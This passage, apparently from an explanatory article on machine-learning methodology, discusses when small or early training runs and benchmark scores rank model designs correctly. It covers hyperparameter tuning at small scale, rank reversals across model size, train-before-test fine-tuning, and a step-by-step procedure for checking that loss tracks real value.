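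Early loss partly measures how fast a model learns, and models that learn quickly at first don't always turn out well. The models also began to train partly on their own output at step 200, just before the early measurement at the quarter mark, step 225. Jiang and colleagues trained models with only a few million parameters on artificial data, so the difference between −0.93 and −0.42 may not carry over to large models. But a developer who wants to stop weak runs early should still check whether early loss ranks models well, even if final loss does.

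### Ranking by small runs

Developers often test designs on small models and use the best one for a large model. This can fail if a design is better only at small sizes. Suppose design A has a loss of 2.0 + 4/√N and design B has a loss of 1.9 + 5/√N, where N is the number of parameters in millions. Tests on models with fewer than 100 million parameters would favor A, even though B has the lower loss above that size.

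| Parameters | Loss of design A | Loss of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| 25 million | 2.80 | 2.90 |
| 100 million | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 400 million | 2.20 | 2.15 |

A developer who compares small models directly will choose A, which is the wrong design above 100 million parameters. Fitting curves to the losses at the two smallest sizes can predict the reversal, but only if the measurements are very accurate. If B's loss at 25 million parameters is measured as 2.93 instead of 2.90, the same calculation predicts that A will be better by 0.07 at 400 million, when it is actually worse by 0.05.

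Poor tuning causes errors much larger than this. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the loss of larger models from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tested four combinations of hyperparameters (settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate) at each size, they found no usable trend. With 64, the trend was clear but the predictions were imprecise, and with 256 the predictions were accurate.

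Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 28% chance of including at least one such setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A 95% chance takes 37 tries for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. A comparison of two small models after a few tries each may reflect lucky settings rather than a better design.

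Lourie and colleagues applied their approach to normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. They found that placing these layers before each block works better as models grow. Researchers had taken years to settle this question with larger experiments.

The study assumes, following 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss. If so, developers can use loss to rank model designs, but according to the study, choosing training data probably requires other methods. For DataDecide, a 2025 project, Magnusson and colleagues released models trained on different text collections so that developers can test whether small runs identify the best collection. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined 200 of its checkpoints, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and found no trend between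 loss and scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Another study, whose models covered a wider range of losses, did find a trend. The losses of small runs may therefore be too similar to rank text collections by a particular benchmark.

### Fine-tuning every model before testing

Rankings can also disagree because some models have been trained more on a benchmark's style of question. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 55% on each of two arithmetic tests when they have been trained on the question format, and both score 10 points lower when they haven't. If A was trained only on the first test's format and B only on the second's, A leads on the first test by 60% to 45% and B leads on the second by 55% to 50%. Fine-tuning both models on each format before testing puts A ahead on both.

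Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt proposed this procedure, called train-before-test. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), they found that model rankings often differed substantially between related tasks and became more consistent when every model received the same fine-tuning first. The 2026 paper replaces the fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. This also made rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agree more closely, and it did not change rankings that already agreed.

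Disagreement between two benchmarks is weak evidence that pretraining loss ranks models wrongly, because the benchmarks may be measuring how familiar each model is with their tasks. However, the ranking after fine-tuning is the right one only for a developer who plans to fine-tune. Someone who will use a model as it is should test it without fine-tuning, because familiarity with the task is then part of its value. Two benchmarks can also agree without either one measuring what the user needs.

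### How to check whether loss tracks value

A developer can test a fit score before relying on it. Suppose a company wants to choose among eight mixtures of training text for an assistant that answers customers' questions.

1. **Fix the budget.** Every candidate gets the same model size, training compute, fine-tuning and number of attempts per question. The models should be as close as possible to the size the company will use.
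2. **Vary one choice.** Only the text mixture changes, and every candidate gets the same amount of hyperparameter tuning. The company measures loss on one shared set of customer conversations, in bits per character if the tokenisers differ. If the choice changes the training loss itself, as the number of negatives did for the shopping models, the company needs a separate score that means the same thing for every candidate.
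3. **Measure the noise.** Training each candidate from several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, a candidate that is truly one point better will look worse in 24% of single-run comparisons. With four runs of each, this falls to 8%.
4. **Measure the target outcome.** Here that is the share of customers' questions the fine-tuned assistant resolves. If half of the variation in this measure is noise, even a perfect fit score would have an expected correlation of only about 0.71 with it.
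5. **Compare the rankings within the budget.** The company calculates the rank correlation and how much value it would lose by choosing the candidate with the lowest loss. Eight candidates give a much stronger test than four, since one random ranking in 24 puts four candidates in exactly the right order.
6. **Repeat the comparison under the expected shift.** If the company will soon launch a new product, it should test the same candidates on questions about that product. It should also repeat the comparison at a second budget before using small runs to choose a large model, and keep the results for each budget separate.
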